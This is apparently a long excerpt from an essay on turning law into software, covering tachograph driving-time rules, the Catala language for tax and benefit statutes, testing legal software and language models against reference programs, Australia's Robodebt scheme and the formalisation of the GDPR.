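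Suppose a driver drives for 120 minutes, stops for 20, drives for 150 and stops for 30. The first stop turns on the switch and leaves the driving stopwatch at 120. The stopwatch reaches 270 during the second stretch, just within the limit, and the second stop resets it. If the driver takes the 30-minute break first and the 20-minute break second, the total break time is the same, but the second break is too short to reset the stopwatch. It still shows 270, so one more minute of driving traps the automaton in the *drive* state, and it rejects the record.

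Müller and Joosten went through the regulation article by article in this way and arrived at 12 states and 17 constants. Where the law allows a choice, the automaton accepts the record if at least one option satisfies the rules. For example, Article 8.9 lets a weekly rest that spans two weeks count towards either of them.

Even experts make mistakes in such work. Müller and Joosten convert the difference between 45 and 24 hours into 1,560 minutes, when it is 1,260, and give two different constants the same name. The first error is harmless because the number only sets a stopwatch's upper limit, but a similar error in a guard would change the encoded rule.

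### How fast the checking is, and on what assumptions

To check a record w against an automaton A, the algorithm needs time of the order of

‖A‖² · B · |w|

where ‖A‖ is the size of the automaton, |w| is the length of the record and B is the number of possible combinations of stopwatch readings. Doubling the length of the record only doubles the time. However, B is roughly the product of all the maximum readings, and for the constants in Regulation 561 Müller and Joosten put this product at a 41-digit number. This is a worst case. A sensible program would track only the combinations that a given record can produce, which should be far fewer.

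Müller and Joosten also show that no general method is likely to remove this factor. A problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it grows only polynomially with everything except some small quantity, however fast it grows with that quantity. Here the small quantity is the number of states, letters, stopwatches and moves, and everything else includes constants like 10,080. Computer scientists believe that not all problems in a series of classes called the W-hierarchy are fixed-parameter tractable. Müller and Joosten prove that if checking stopwatch automata were, every problem in the hierarchy would be too. For laws with only two kinds of activity, they need the slightly stronger assumption that even the lowest class, W[1], contains a problem that is not fixed-parameter tractable, usually written FPT ≠ W[1]. The corresponding limit for monadic second-order logic,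 which they take from Markus Frick and Martin Grohe, assumes that P ≠ NP.

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. The hypothesis would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1], though that could still be true. The refutation does not affect the results about stopwatch automata or the figure of 10^2784, which is a count and needs no assumption.

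### Nine hours that count as four and a half

A fast checker can still produce absurd results if it applies the rules exactly as written. Regulation 2016/799 has two rules for converting second-by-second activity into minutes. A minute between two minutes of driving counts as driving. Any other minute counts as the activity with the longest unbroken stretch within it, or the later one in a tie.

The first of these rules prevents a driver from alternating one minute of driving with one minute of rest and having only half the time count. It does not work for stops of two minutes. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, describe a driver who drives for one minute, stands still for two and drives for one more, then repeats this 135 times. Each round lasts four minutes and adds two minutes of driving:

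- time on the road: 135 × 4 = 540 minutes, or 9 hours
- driving time: 135 × 2 = 270 minutes, or 4.5 hours

The driver has therefore driven for exactly as long as the law allows without a break, although nine hours have passed and no stop has lasted more than two minutes. Joosten and Montoya García admit that the pattern is artificial, but such a driver would be exhausted, and preventing exhaustion is the point of the regulation. (Researchers have also begun to search statutes for loopholes of this kind automatically.)

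### A clock that is 27 seconds out

The conversion from seconds to minutes also depends on when each minute starts. The rules require tachographs to use UTC, the world's standard time, which includes occasional leap seconds to keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Joosten and Montoya García report that all tachographs instead use UNIX time, the usual time count in computing, which ignores leap seconds. They put the difference at 27 seconds and describe a five-hour pattern of activity that counts entirely as rest under UNIX time but entirely as driving under UTC, which breaks the 4.5-hour limit.

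A simple pattern shows how this can happen. A driver alternates 30 seconds of driving with 30 seconds of rest for five hours, starting each stretch of driving 15 seconds before a new minute. The two clocks then divide the same seconds differently:

| Clock | Contents of each minute | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| First clock | 15 s driving, 30 s rest, 15 s driving | Rest |
| Clock 27 seconds behind | 18 s rest, 30 s driving, 12 s rest | Driving |

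Both clocks register 30 seconds of driving in each minute, but the first splits the driving in two and the second splits the rest.

The danger is real but narrower than Joosten and Montoya García suggest. Standard UNIX time skips leap seconds, so its minutes still begin when UTC minutes do. The 27-second difference appears when one program includes leap seconds in its count and another reads that count as if it did not. But Joosten and Montoya García also cite differences of around 8% between the two clocks in real recorded driving time, so the problem may not be confined to invented patterns.

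### Rest that a driver owes from long ago

A driver who takes a short weekly rest must make up the missing hours in one block before the end of the third week after it. At least one of any two consecutive weekly rests must be a full 45 hours. De Almeida Borges and colleagues show that, together, these rules can make the legality of one week depend on another week arbitrarily far away.

Their driver rests for 44, 45, 45, 45, 24 and 45 hours in six consecutive weeks. Week 1 is one hour short, so the driver has to find an hour in week 2, 3 or 4:

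- If week 2 gives up an hour, it has only 44 left. Weeks 1 and 2 are then both short, which is illegal.
- If week 4 gives up an hour, weeks 4 and 5 are both short.
- If week 3 gives up an hour, it becomes short itself, and the driver owes an hour by the end of week 6. Week 4 cannot supply it, because weeks 3 and 4 would both be short. Week 5 is already at the 24-hour minimum, and taking an hour from week 6 would make weeks 5 and 6 both short.

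The six weeks are therefore illegal, but neither the first five nor the last five contain a breach on their own. Without week 1, there is no missing hour to make up. Without week 6, the driver may still make up the hour with a longer rest that week. Adding more 45-hour weeks in the middle only carries the missing hour forward, two or three weeks at a time, so the first and last weeks can be any distance apart.

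The example leaves out daily rests. The regulation lets drivers add the missing hours to any rest of at least nine hours, so a driver could make up the missing time by resting an hour longer one night. The problem arises only for a driver who never does this.

De Almeida Borges and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, under which the weekly rests in every four consecutive weeks must total at least 180 hours, with at least one full rest in every two weeks. A program could check this four weeks at a time. The rule is much stricter than the current law, although they believe it keeps the spirit of the original. A driver who rests for 45, 45, 45 and 24 hours has a total of 159 and breaks the new rule immediately, whereas under the current law the driver has three weeks to make up the missing 21 hours. Under the new rule, a driver who normally rests for 45 hours could never take a short rest without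 saving up extra hours first. Like GPT-4's translations, the redraft looks right but encodes a different law.

The law has also changed since 2006. Regulation 2020/1054 lets drivers on international goods transport take two short weekly rests in a row while abroad, under certain conditions, but they must then make up the hours before the next weekly rest. The argument above depends on the ban on consecutive short rests, so it no longer works as it stands for these drivers, though it still works for domestic transport. Müller and Joosten's 2023 automaton also follows the 2006 wording and would need new states or guards for the exception.

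A similar problem arises when a long rest spans two weeks. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) imagines a driver who takes no weekly rest until noon on Sunday and then rests until the following Saturday. The rest can count towards either week but not both. If it counts towards the first, the driver has no weekly rest in the second and can be fined, despite having rested for nearly all of that week. If the driver starts another such rest the next day, a Sunday, that one can count towards the second week, and the gap moves to the third. The driver can repeat this for months. Companies have to keep tachograph records for only a year, so the evidence of the original breach may be gone by the time the gap shows.

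### Ten-hour days from Sunday to Monday

Some verdicts depend on which program the police use. Article 6.1 allows a driver to extend the daily driving time from nine to ten hours at most twice a week. A week runs from midnight at the start of Monday to midnight at the end of Sunday, but daily driving time covers all driving between one daily rest and the next, so it can begin on Sunday evening and end on Monday morning. The regulation does not determine which week such a day belongs to, so programs can assign it to different weeks.

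Suppose a driver drives for ten hours on Tuesday, on Thursday, and again from Sunday evening to Monday morning. The last drive is a breach if it counts towards the old week, because it is the third extension, but it is legal if it counts towards the new week, where it is the first extension and leaves the driver one more that week.

Müller and Joosten's automaton always assigns a weekly rest period that spans two weeks to the new week. Other tachograph readers differ. *Police Controller* lets the user either fix the assignment or have the program pick the one that leads to the smallest fine. Joosten and Montoya García rightly conclude that the different programs implement different laws. The same driver with the same record could get a fine from one police force and not from another, even though both programs work as their makers intended.

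This ambiguity arises because the legislators did not consider a case that can occur every weekend. Unlike an open-textured word such as "vehicle", the terms "week" and "ten hours" are clear, and Article 4 defines the week.

The regulation has other gaps that a programmer has to fill. For example, a new driver who has not yet taken a daily rest has no daily driving time to limit under the regulation's definition. The English text of Article 8.2 requires that a driver "shall have taken" a new daily rest within 24 hours. Jespersen and colleagues point out that, if this means the rest must be over by then, no driver could extend a daily rest into a weekly one, as Article 8.3 allows. The Portuguese version avoids this problem because it only requires the driver to take the rest within that time. Programmers working from the English and Portuguese versions could therefore read them correctly and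 still write different programs.

### Wrong fines and a verified clock

Drivers have apparently been fined because of such errors. Joosten (2022), in *Legal certified software through proof assistants*, reports that "tons of fines were erroneous and successfully rebutted", but gives no number. De Almeida Borges and colleagues also write that many automated verdicts are wrong, and that drivers may be fined immediately or sometimes even imprisoned because of them.

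These claims need some caution because Joosten, a logician at the University of Barcelona, co-wrote all of this research. Jespersen and colleagues also disclose that their project received funding from Formal Vindications, a company that develops legal software for road transport and so benefits if people distrust the existing programs. This matters for claims about how common wrongful fines are, but not for the driving patterns, which anyone can check by hand.

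Courts have also had to deal with the calculations. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, cite three judgments on disputes over the regulation:

- a police court in Cambrai, France, in September 2017
- the local court in Cologne, Germany, in February 2019
- an administrative court in Valladolid, Spain, in 2019

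The sources do not report what the French and German courts decided. According to Joosten, the court in Valladolid ruled out a fine because no authority had officially approved ("homologated") the software behind it. The ruling concerns whether the state may rely on an unapproved program. It does not establish that the program had made a mistake or that approval would have caught one.

Joosten's group set out to build software that provably contains no errors. They found so many ambiguities in the driving rules that they began with the clock, which seemed unproblematic. The resulting FV Time library converts calendar times into counts of seconds and back, including leap seconds, and adds and subtracts times. For example, it converts 10:20:00 UTC on 11 February 2022 into 1644574827, which is 27 more than the standard UNIX count of 1644574800.

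The group wrote the library in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant. Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs, including proofs that code meets its specification. Coq's basic numbers are convenient for proofs but impractical for calculation. They represent 3 as "the successor of the successor of the successor of zero", so a timestamp would need more than a billion successors. The group therefore had to prove that results about these numbers carry over to ordinary machine integers. The best proof of some other statements was to try every case, so the group also built tools for that.

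FV Time handles leap seconds, but it doesn't check whether anyone has driven for too long. A formal proof of this kind also couldn't settle which week a Sunday night belongs to. Joosten ends a list of requirements for approving legal software by asking whether the formal specification is the intended one, which a proof assistant cannot establish.

### Article 6.1 in two languages

If programmers have to fill the gaps anyway, legislators could write such laws in a formal language from the start. Guintchev and colleagues tried this with Article 6.1, using Gallina, the specification language of Rocq. The central line is:

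`is_weeklyDP w ==> all is_leq_10 w && count is_gt_9 w <= 2`

The line means that if w is a proper list of the daily driving times in a week, no entry exceeds 10 hours and at most two exceed 9. The list 9, 10, 8, 10, 9 passes, but 10, 10, 10 fails because three entries exceed 9.

The formula is precise, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a Sunday-to-Monday shift belongs in w. That depends on the function `is_weeklyDP`, which Guintchev and colleagues assume someone has already defined. Because the formula is an "if" statement, it is also true for any list that is not a proper week, so a garbled record counts as compliant. For simplicity, the formula uses whole hours, so someone has to decide how to round a day of nine and a half hours. A legislature that adopted it would still have to settle all three points, although a formal language at least makes them harder to overlook.

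Guintchev and colleagues then compared natural and formal language against five legal principles:

| Principle | Natural language | Formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Legality: authorities act on the basis of the law | Fits legal tradition, but is more likely to lead to faulty software | Allows proof that software follows the specification, but hardly fits the current legal system |
| Legal certainty: people can foresee the consequences of their acts | Familiar to citizens, but leaves terms underspecified or gives them unusual meanings | Has one exact meaning, but most citizens cannot read it |
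| No arbitrariness: decisions have a sufficient basis | Programmers resolve ambiguities without having to justify their choice | The same record always gets the same verdict |
| Motivation: authorities give reasons for decisions | Officials can cite the article, but their reasons may not match what the software did | Running a program gives no reasons, though a proof of correctness partly makes up for this |
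| Clarity: citizens can understand rules and decisions | The text is easy to read, but the software may still be a black box | Most people cannot understand the rule, and the data behind a decision are hard to retrieve |

They leave the balance between the two to democratic decision. They do not cover languages designed to sit between law and code, such as Catala, which programmers have used for French tax and benefit rules.

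The comparison probably understates how arbitrary formal language can be. A program that always assigns Sunday night to the old week is consistent, but if nobody can justify that choice, consistency only means that it harms every driver equally. The real advantage of a formal law is that the legislature would have to make the choice in public, whereas at present a software company makes it and the driver may never find out.

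Natural language is also less clear than the table suggests. Article 6.1 is easy to read, but a driver still cannot work out from it whether next Sunday's shift is legal. For rules like this one, which are almost entirely numerical, legislators could publish an official formal version alongside the ordinary text. They would then have to decide which version prevails when the two conflict.

### What the tachograph cannot see

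The regulation defines driving time as the driving activity that the equipment records or the driver enters by hand, but it does not define driving. Joosten and Montoya García point out that this uses movement as a proxy for driving. A driver stopped at a red light is still driving. Checking whether the engine is running would be no better, since a driver may leave it on for the air conditioning while asleep.

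Joosten and Montoya García give the example of a driver whose lorry stands still between two hours of driving. The driver may have gone for a walk or been stuck in a traffic jam. They argue that the tachograph can't distinguish the two because it measures only motion, so a traffic jam can look like rest. In practice, digital tachographs switch to "other work" when the vehicle stops, unless the driver selects rest. The record then depends on the driver's selection, and drivers who are short of rest have a reason to select it. The nine-hour pattern works whether its two-minute stops are recorded as rest or other work, because neither adds to the driving time.

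Newer tachographs record more than older ones, but not whether a driver in a stationary cab is resting. New lorries have needed the second version of the "smart" tachograph since August 2023. It uses satellite positioning to log border crossings, among other things, which helps police enforce rules on where a company may operate. It also makes tampering with the motion sensor harder to hide.

The tachograph does not stop the lorry when a driver exceeds a limit. The police enforce the limits and can fine a driver at the roadside based on the program's result. The regulation also makes transport companies liable for their drivers' breaches, which makes sense because companies set the schedules. A driver who wants to contest a fine is in a weak position because, as Guintchev and colleagues note, the burden of proving a malfunction falls on the person affected. That person usually has no access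 to the source code and has to guess from the text of the law how the program reached its result.

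## Tax and benefit rules as code in France, and an unlawful rule automated in Australia

Software also calculates people's taxes and benefits, and its mistakes can cost them far more than a roadside fine. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe the French military's payroll system, which had to handle 174 kinds of bonus and supplement. Some military families received a pay cheque for three cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums. Merigoux and colleagues blame the gap between those who know the law and those who write the code. They designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, to close that gap.

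In French agencies, lawyers usually describe the rules in ordinary French, and programmers turn the description into code, often without reading the statute. Staff at one agency told Merigoux and colleagues that programmers spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the description means. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together. They copy one paragraph of the law into a file and write the code for it directly underneath before going on to the next. If parliament later amends a paragraph, the programmer can see which lines of code to change.

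### General rules and exceptions

A statute usually gives the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes several pages later. Programmers tend to test for the exceptions first, so their code stops resembling the law. Catala avoids this by using default logic, in which a rule holds unless something overrides it. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion, for example when a taxpayer turns out to fall under an exception.

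The main example in *Catala* is Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home keep some of the profit tax-free. A seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the last five years. The general limit on the tax-free profit is $250,000. A married couple filing jointly gets $500,000 if at least one of them meets the ownership requirement, both meet the residence requirement and neither has used the exemption in the past two years. In slightly simplified form, the code for the limit is:

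```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

The name `paragraph_A_applies` stands for the conditions on couples, which the program defines separately. To find the limit, the program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value, and if none applies, it uses the general rule. If two apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, because either the programmer or the legislature has made a mistake.

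Suppose the sellers make a profit of $600,000 and have owned the home for three years:

| Sellers | Tax-free | Taxable |
|---|---|---|
| Single person who lived there for three years | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Married couple who both lived there for three years | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Married couple, one of whom lived there for only one year | $250,000 | $350,000 |

The last couple does not qualify for the exception. Another paragraph gives them the sum of the limits they would have had if unmarried, which are $250,000 for one and nothing for the other. The program therefore has to apply the rule for single people to each spouse separately.

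Writing the code also forces the lawyer and the programmer to settle details that a reader might skip. For example, "two years" could mean 730 or 731 days, and a regulation on Section 121 sets it at 730. The statute also leaves implicit that the periods of ownership and residence do not have to overlap. Settling such details is slow, and four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of the section, although it is one of the hardest in the tax code.

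Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to show that the central step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. Lawyers still have to read the Catala code to check that it matches the statute. To test how well they can do this, the researchers reversed one comparison in part of the Section 121 code to introduce an error, then gave the code to 18 law students with no programming experience. After a short question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but it also suggests that a lawyer's certification is weak evidence that a program matches the law unless the lawyer has had much more training.

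### Two years after 29 February

Section 121 also gives a widowed person the $500,000 limit if they sell the home no later than two years after their spouse's death. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, ask when this period ends if the spouse died on 29 February. Adding two years to 29 February 2004 gives 28 February 2006 in Java's standard date library, but 1 March 2006 in the date tool from Coreutils, a standard set of Unix programs.

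Suppose a widow sells her home on 1 March 2006 at a profit of $400,000 and meets all the other conditions. A program that uses the Java library counts the sale as a day late, applies the $250,000 limit and calculates tax on $150,000, while a program that uses Coreutils calculates no tax. The programmers could both have written their code without knowing that the date calculation involved a choice.

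Legal systems count months differently, so no single method of calculating dates is correct everywhere. When a deadline counted in months would fall on a date that does not exist, such as 30 February, French civil procedure rounds it down to the last day of the month. Acts of the Council of the European Communities treat a month as 30 days, while India's Supreme Court held that months vary in length for customs purposes. Monat and colleagues wrote a library that lets the programmer round up, round down or stop with an error. Catala stops by default, on the view that the direction of rounding is a legal rule that needs a legal justification.

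The result also depends on when the program rounds. Adding one year and one month to 29 February 2020 gives 29 March 2021 if the program rounds only after adding both. If it rounds up after each step, adding the year gives 1 March 2021, and adding the month then gives 1 April 2021.

Monat and colleagues also built an analysis that finds these cases before they affect a claimant. It follows the program with dates rounded up and with dates rounded down, and reports any comparison whose result could differ, with the dates responsible. It found several ambiguities in a Catala version of the French housing benefit rules. Some of these rules compare a claimant's age with a limit, but the program receives a date of birth, and someone born on 29 February could reach the limit on either 28 February or 1 March. The researchers rounded up for the time being and tried to ask the responsible agencies.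 They would prefer to calculate the benefit both ways and pay the higher amount, which fits a general principle of French social security law. That seems right, and the principle is easy to put into code once somebody has noticed the problem.

### What the French benefit rules revealed

The first large Catala program covered French family benefits, which depend on household income, where the family lives and the number of children, among other things. The rules take up 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders. Merigoux and colleagues compared their program with the government's online simulator and found no differences. The simulator did not offer the case of a child in the care of social services, however, so they read its source code, which is part of the open project OpenFisca. They found that the code wrongly applied an income limit to one-child families in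 France's overseas territories, who are exempt from it. OpenFisca's programmers corrected the error after the researchers reported it. The comparison had not revealed the error, evidently because none of the test households was a one-child overseas family with income above the limit.

Housing benefits are a much larger case, with more than 5.5 million recipients and about €18 billion in payments a year. Reforms since 1945 have left six ways of calculating them. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) wanted to compare the law with the software of CNAF, the national family benefits fund. The fund's main program was written in COBOL, an old language, and was unreadable in its published form. The fund had not published a newer one, so they wrote their own version from 106 pages of law. This took 50 hours of work in pairs and 120 hours of legal research and other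 programming. Merigoux (2023) points out in *Experience report* that few earlier projects had tried to replicate software that an administration already used.

Some of the errors they found were in the law itself. One government order printed "459 €" instead of "59,47 €", nearly eight times too much, and another left out a table of figures needed for the calculation. The government corrected both in July 2022. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article on the same research, treats errors in published texts as a normal part of administration. If so, code that follows the published text exactly would sometimes be wrong, and the programmer has to recognise when the text may contain an error.

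The article also identifies three kinds of small choice that programmers make unnoticed: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". For example, the application form asks for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably to make the calculation easier. It also simplifies the questions about family circumstances in a way that could confuse applicants. In one borderline case, the software favours the claimant, perhaps without anyone noticing. It seems that no politician made these small policy decisions.

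The ministries have little power to correct such choices. In 2022 Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani reported that the ministries supervising the fund had neither access to its source code nor the expertise to inspect it. The fund chose the improvement targets that the ministries set for it. Engineers at the housing ministry, not lawyers, write the detailed regulations, and they rewrite a rule if the fund tells them its software cannot implement it.

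### Testing other systems against a reference program

The French tax authority has been willing to modernise its software with help from researchers. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) reports that the authority was officially moving its income tax system to Mlang, a tool that translates its existing tax code into modern programming languages. Mlang is separate from Catala, and it is unclear whether any authority relied on Catala for live decisions by late 2026. But even if a Catala program has no official status, people can test the official software against it.

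A Catala program can serve as what software testers call an oracle, a trusted source of correct answers. The tester makes up many households, runs each through both the Catala program and the system under test, and compares the amounts. When the amounts differ, a lawyer reads the relevant paragraph of the law and decides which is right. The system under test can be an old mainframe or a language model. For a language model, the tester only needs to describe each household in words.

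*Software Engineering Methods For AI-Driven Deductive Legal Reasoning* (Padhye, 2024) gives an example of such a test. Alice and Bob are married, both under 65, and filed a joint American tax return for 2018 with an adjusted gross income of $216,350. They take only the standard deduction of $12,000 each, so their taxable income is $192,350. Any other answer is wrong, however convincing the model's explanation. Even a model that gets the figure right may have misread a rule that this case does not depend on, so the choice of cases matters.

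Padhye borrows several methods for choosing test cases. One is mutation testing, which involves deliberately changing a rule and looking for a case where the change alters the answer. For example, American taxpayers get an extra deduction for a spouse aged 65 or over, but only if they can also claim an exemption for that spouse. If every older spouse in the test cases qualifies for the exemption, the tests would not reveal that a model ignored this condition. A couple who file separately, where the older spouse has their own income, would reveal it. The tests for Fluffy's contract would have failed a mutation test, since deleting the night condition changed none of the outputs.

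Another method checks whether a property holds across many cases. Padhye asked Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, whether the standard deduction for a single person could ever fall from one year to the next between 2018 and 2025. The model answered no, on the grounds that the statute only provides for increases. But the law measures each increase from 2017 prices. If prices rose by 10% and then fell back to 5% above their 2017 level, the deduction would fall too. A tester could run thousands of possible price histories through a reference program and find such a drop without relying on anyone's reading of the word "increase".

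The reference code used to check a translation can also be wrong. Han and colleagues found that a model's translation of the tax forms handled widowed taxpayers correctly where their reference code did not. Publishing the code helps because anyone who disagrees with a result can look up the paragraph of law and the lines of code that produced it.

### Searching statutes for loopholes

People can use the same methods to look for loopholes. Let φ be the rules and ψ a statement of what the rules are for. A loophole is a trace that satisfies φ but not ψ, and a model-checker can search for one. Suppose φ is the drivers' hours regulation and ψ requires that nobody spends nine hours on the road without a stop of at least 15 minutes. The driver who alternates one minute of driving with short stops satisfies φ but violates ψ. Writing ψ is usually the hard part, because legislatures seldom define their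 purpose as exactly as their rules.

Shelter Check, which the law professor Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed in 2022, would apply this idea to tax. Legislators and tax officials would run a draft law through an AI system that looks for ways to avoid tax by combining the new rules with existing ones. They could then close a tax shelter before anyone uses it. This would be a large improvement, because the authorities usually learn about a shelter from the returns of people who have already profited from it.

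The Yale law professor Scott Shapiro makes a similar comparison between law and software in *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026). He describes how Microsoft started using a model-checker on device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as printers. Faulty drivers were one cause of the "Blue Screen of Death", and the checker could catch bugs before a driver shipped. Shapiro argues that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do by applying rules more literally than their writers did. The analogy is good, but Microsoft's engineers could state fairly easily what a driver must never do, whereas people disagree about whether a tax saving is abuse or good planning.

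Language models can now look for loopholes in the ordinary text of a law, without a formalisation. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a German project that used them to find a "substantial number" of vulnerabilities in German law. As far as the project's members know, none of these had been recorded before. They published only those they thought people could not use to cause serious harm. They expect that lawmakers will have to make legislation much more robust if legal reasoning becomes cheap.

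Tax avoiders can use these tools too. According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of course notes on an interview with Shapiro, he regards this as inevitable, since a system that can work out what a law requires can also work out how to get around it. The legislature's main advantage is that it can search a draft for loopholes before the law takes effect, but it has no such advantage with laws already in force, which anyone can search now.

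### Robodebt

Testing and loophole searches depend on the agency wanting its software to follow the law. Merigoux (2022) notes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the machines cannot reason about law, so the programmer has to make sure that a program captures both the letter and the intent of the law. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the instructions to the programmers were unlawful.

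The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. The amount someone could receive depended on their income in each fortnight. The government's computers compared the income recipients had reported with their annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match, the government asked the recipient to explain the difference. When people did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system divided the annual income by the number of fortnights and treated the average as what they had earned in each one. Before the scheme, staff had usually asked employers for payroll records.

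A simplified example shows how this created debts that nobody owed. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the second half and claims the full benefit. She reports everything correctly.

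| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | None | A$500 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due according to the average | None claimed | A$50 |

Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. That income would reduce her benefit by half of A$900, leaving A$50. The system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

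If b(y) is the benefit due for a fortnight with income y, the law required the government to calculate b(y) separately for each fortnight. The scheme instead used b(Y/26) for every fortnight, where Y is the income for the whole year. The two methods agree for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of a year are likely to have incomes that vary. Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour, though this helped recipients little because the scheme was looking for debts. For example, someone who was on this benefit all year and earned nothing in half the fortnights and A$200 in the others would appear to be entitled to an average of A$25 a fortnight more than the law allowed.

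The software averaged incomes as its specification required. A programmer could have proved that it divided every annual income correctly and always reached the specified result. A reference program based on the statute would have given a different result in the first test with an uneven income. It would also have shown a deeper problem, that nobody can calculate the debt from the annual total alone. A lawful program would have had to stop until someone supplied the fortnightly figures, much as Catala stops when it reaches an ambiguous date.

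The scheme failed in court. Deanna Amato, a recipient, sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid after the government took her tax refund to pay an alleged debt. The government conceded, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared that it had not validly demanded the money, because the information it relied on, including the averaged income, could not establish that Amato owed a debt.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action over the scheme in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to repay what it had collected, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. After the victims' lawyers appealed on the basis of new evidence, it agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the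 court's approval.

Much of that evidence came from a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the social security legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention this advice. In 2018 an outside law firm gave a similar warning in a draft opinion, but the department never had the opinion finalised.

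### Room to interpret and to contest

Critics of code-driven law fear disasters like Robodebt, but they object to much more than bad specifications. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, distinguishes legality, where citizens have some part in making the rules and can argue about what a rule should mean in their case, from legalism, where rules are commands and citizens simply comply. Written law supports legality because somebody has to interpret a text before it affects anyone, and other people can dispute the interpretation. Code that executes itself can change a person's situation before anybody has considered whether the rule fits. On this view, law needs the open texture of legal language, and removing it would be a loss even if the code were accurate.

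Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal philosopher who led the project for which Diver wrote, argued in *Code-driven Law* (2020) that whoever writes a rule in code has to decide in advance how it will apply to future cases. Judges can adapt a written rule when society changes, but code keeps applying the old decision until someone rewrites it, which Hildebrandt calls freezing the future. Fixing the decision in advance also makes loopholes more dangerous. Courts can usually reject an absurd reading of a statute, as the members of the German project acknowledge, but a program that pays out automatically will pay every claim that fits the loophole.

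A calculator can have such effects even without legal force. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose output people treat as legally accurate even when it isn't. A claimant who sees "not eligible" on the screen may never apply, in which case no official or judge looks at the case.

Advocates of "rules as code", which means publishing official rules in machine-readable form, reply that most of them do not want self-executing law. Diver quotes one advocate, Waddington, who calls the approach "applying human intelligence, rather than AI" and wants the code to be traceable to the legislation, without added assumptions about procedure. Two others, de Sousa and Andrews, want officials to draft the code and the text together, so that problems in one lead to changes in the other. On this account, the code is mainly for testing a law before parliament passes it, the text would keep its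 authority, and people could still go to court. Diver accepts that some uses of this kind could strengthen legal protection, and sees the risk mainly in systems where the code itself becomes the law or decides cases automatically.

The advocates' reply is convincing as long as people use a tool like Catala for drafting and testing. It is less so once an agency has a working program and millions of claims to process, because letting the program decide is the easiest option. The French housing rules suggest how this can happen gradually, with regulations rewritten to suit software that nobody ever declared to be law.

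Robodebt partly supports both sides. As the critics would expect, recipients had to disprove a result they could not inspect, often with payslips from years earlier. But the statute was ordinary text, and people did contest the debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in five cases that the government could not base a debt on averaging. Each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government could have challenged the rulings in the tribunal's General Division, whose decisions are public, but it did not, and it kept averaging everyone else's income.

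Open code would have made the averaging easier to find, and the royal commission sensibly recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. The harder problem was getting the government to stop. It had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began, so it would have learned nothing new from a failed test against a reference program. It gave up only when it faced a binding court judgment.

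## Data protection law and what a monitor can observe, block or cause

A court had to stop the unlawful averaging in Robodebt. A program might be able to prevent some breaches of data protection law itself, because much of the conduct the law regulates, such as storing an address or sending a file, happens inside software. The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Some fall on processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf.

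### The DAPRECO knowledge base

In *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues translated most of the GDPR into 966 formulas. These formulas make up the DAPRECO knowledge base, which contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive norms, written in the logic that Wiles later implemented. Robaldo wrote them in about four months, using an editor built for the purpose. They omit Articles 51 to 76, which mostly concern the supervisory authorities, because the group wanted rules for the organisations that process data.

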